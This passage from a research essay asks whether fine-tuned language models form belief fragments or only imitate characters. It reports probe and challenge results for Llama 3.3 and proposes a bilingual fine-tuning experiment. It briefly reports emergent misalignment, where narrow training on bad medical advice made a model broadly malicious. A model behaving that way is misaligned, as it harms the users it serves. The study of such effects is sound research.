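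They used three tests. A truth probe measured how far the model's activations for these statements moved towards those for true ones, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. In a challenge test, they presented a false statement as the model's own and then told the model that many experts disagreed. In a reasoning test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the statement. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 after three kinds of training.

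| Training | Shift on the truth probe | Stood by the statement | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 example answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training uses a written account of the character's outlook and has the model describe itself in character. Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training, here on bad medical advice, makes a model broadly malicious. The last row is not directly comparable with the others because it concerns different statements. Its probe result, for example, comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them.

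The model trained on 300 answers seems to have been imitating the character. It identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time but usually gave up the false statements when challenged, often without dropping the role. It stood by true statements from the same era 64.9% of the time, so it was not just giving in to pressure.

Open Character Training produced something closer to a fragment. The model defended most of the old beliefs and reasoned from them, and it denied modern truths much more often than the original model did. But Sturgeon and colleagues evaluated it with the character's prompt in place. A fragment theorist would also want to test the same model without that prompt. If it then defends modern physics just as firmly, it has a different view for each context, but if it still defends the aether, the training has changed its view in general.

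Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, describe a mechanism that could support imitation. If a capable model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue but the cup is really red, it will answer "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup. In three models of about seven billion parameters, Steele and colleagues found a part of the activations that carries the colour for either kind of question. A separate part, active where the model reads the question, selects whether the answer comes from Anna's belief or from reality, and changing it switched the answer from one colour to the other.

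Their experiments concern beliefs described in the prompt, not knowledge in the weights. But if role-play works similarly, researchers should be able to switch a model playing Darwin to "reality" and have it deny the aether. A fragment should behave differently, because Lewis had no truer map to switch to when he was on the train.

### Correcting one version and checking the other

None of these experiments tests how correcting one claim in one version of a story affects the rest of that version and the other version. Lewis's example suggests a way to do this. Researchers could invent a town with a parallel street and railroad, then fine-tune a model on thousands of English documents in which both run east-west and thousands of Korean documents in which both run north-south. Once the model reliably gave both versions, they could train it on a few English texts in which the street runs northeast-southwest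 and the railroad isn't mentioned.

If the model had an English fragment, its English answer about the railroad should change too, while its Korean answers should stay nearly the same. If it had stored each answer separately, only the English answer about the street should change. Large changes in the Korean answers would mean that the two contexts overlap too much to keep the versions apart. Researchers could estimate that overlap in advance from the model's activations and check whether the change in the Korean answers is close to ds.

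They would still need to rule out that the model is only imitating two groups of writers. They could challenge its answers in each language and use truth probes to see whether it treats only one version as true. They could also ask it, in a single conversation, to draw one map of the town using everything it has learned. A model with two fragments should detect an error in its own beliefs, as Lewis did, whereas a model that was only imitating could report that the English and Korean writers disagree and keep giving either version on request.
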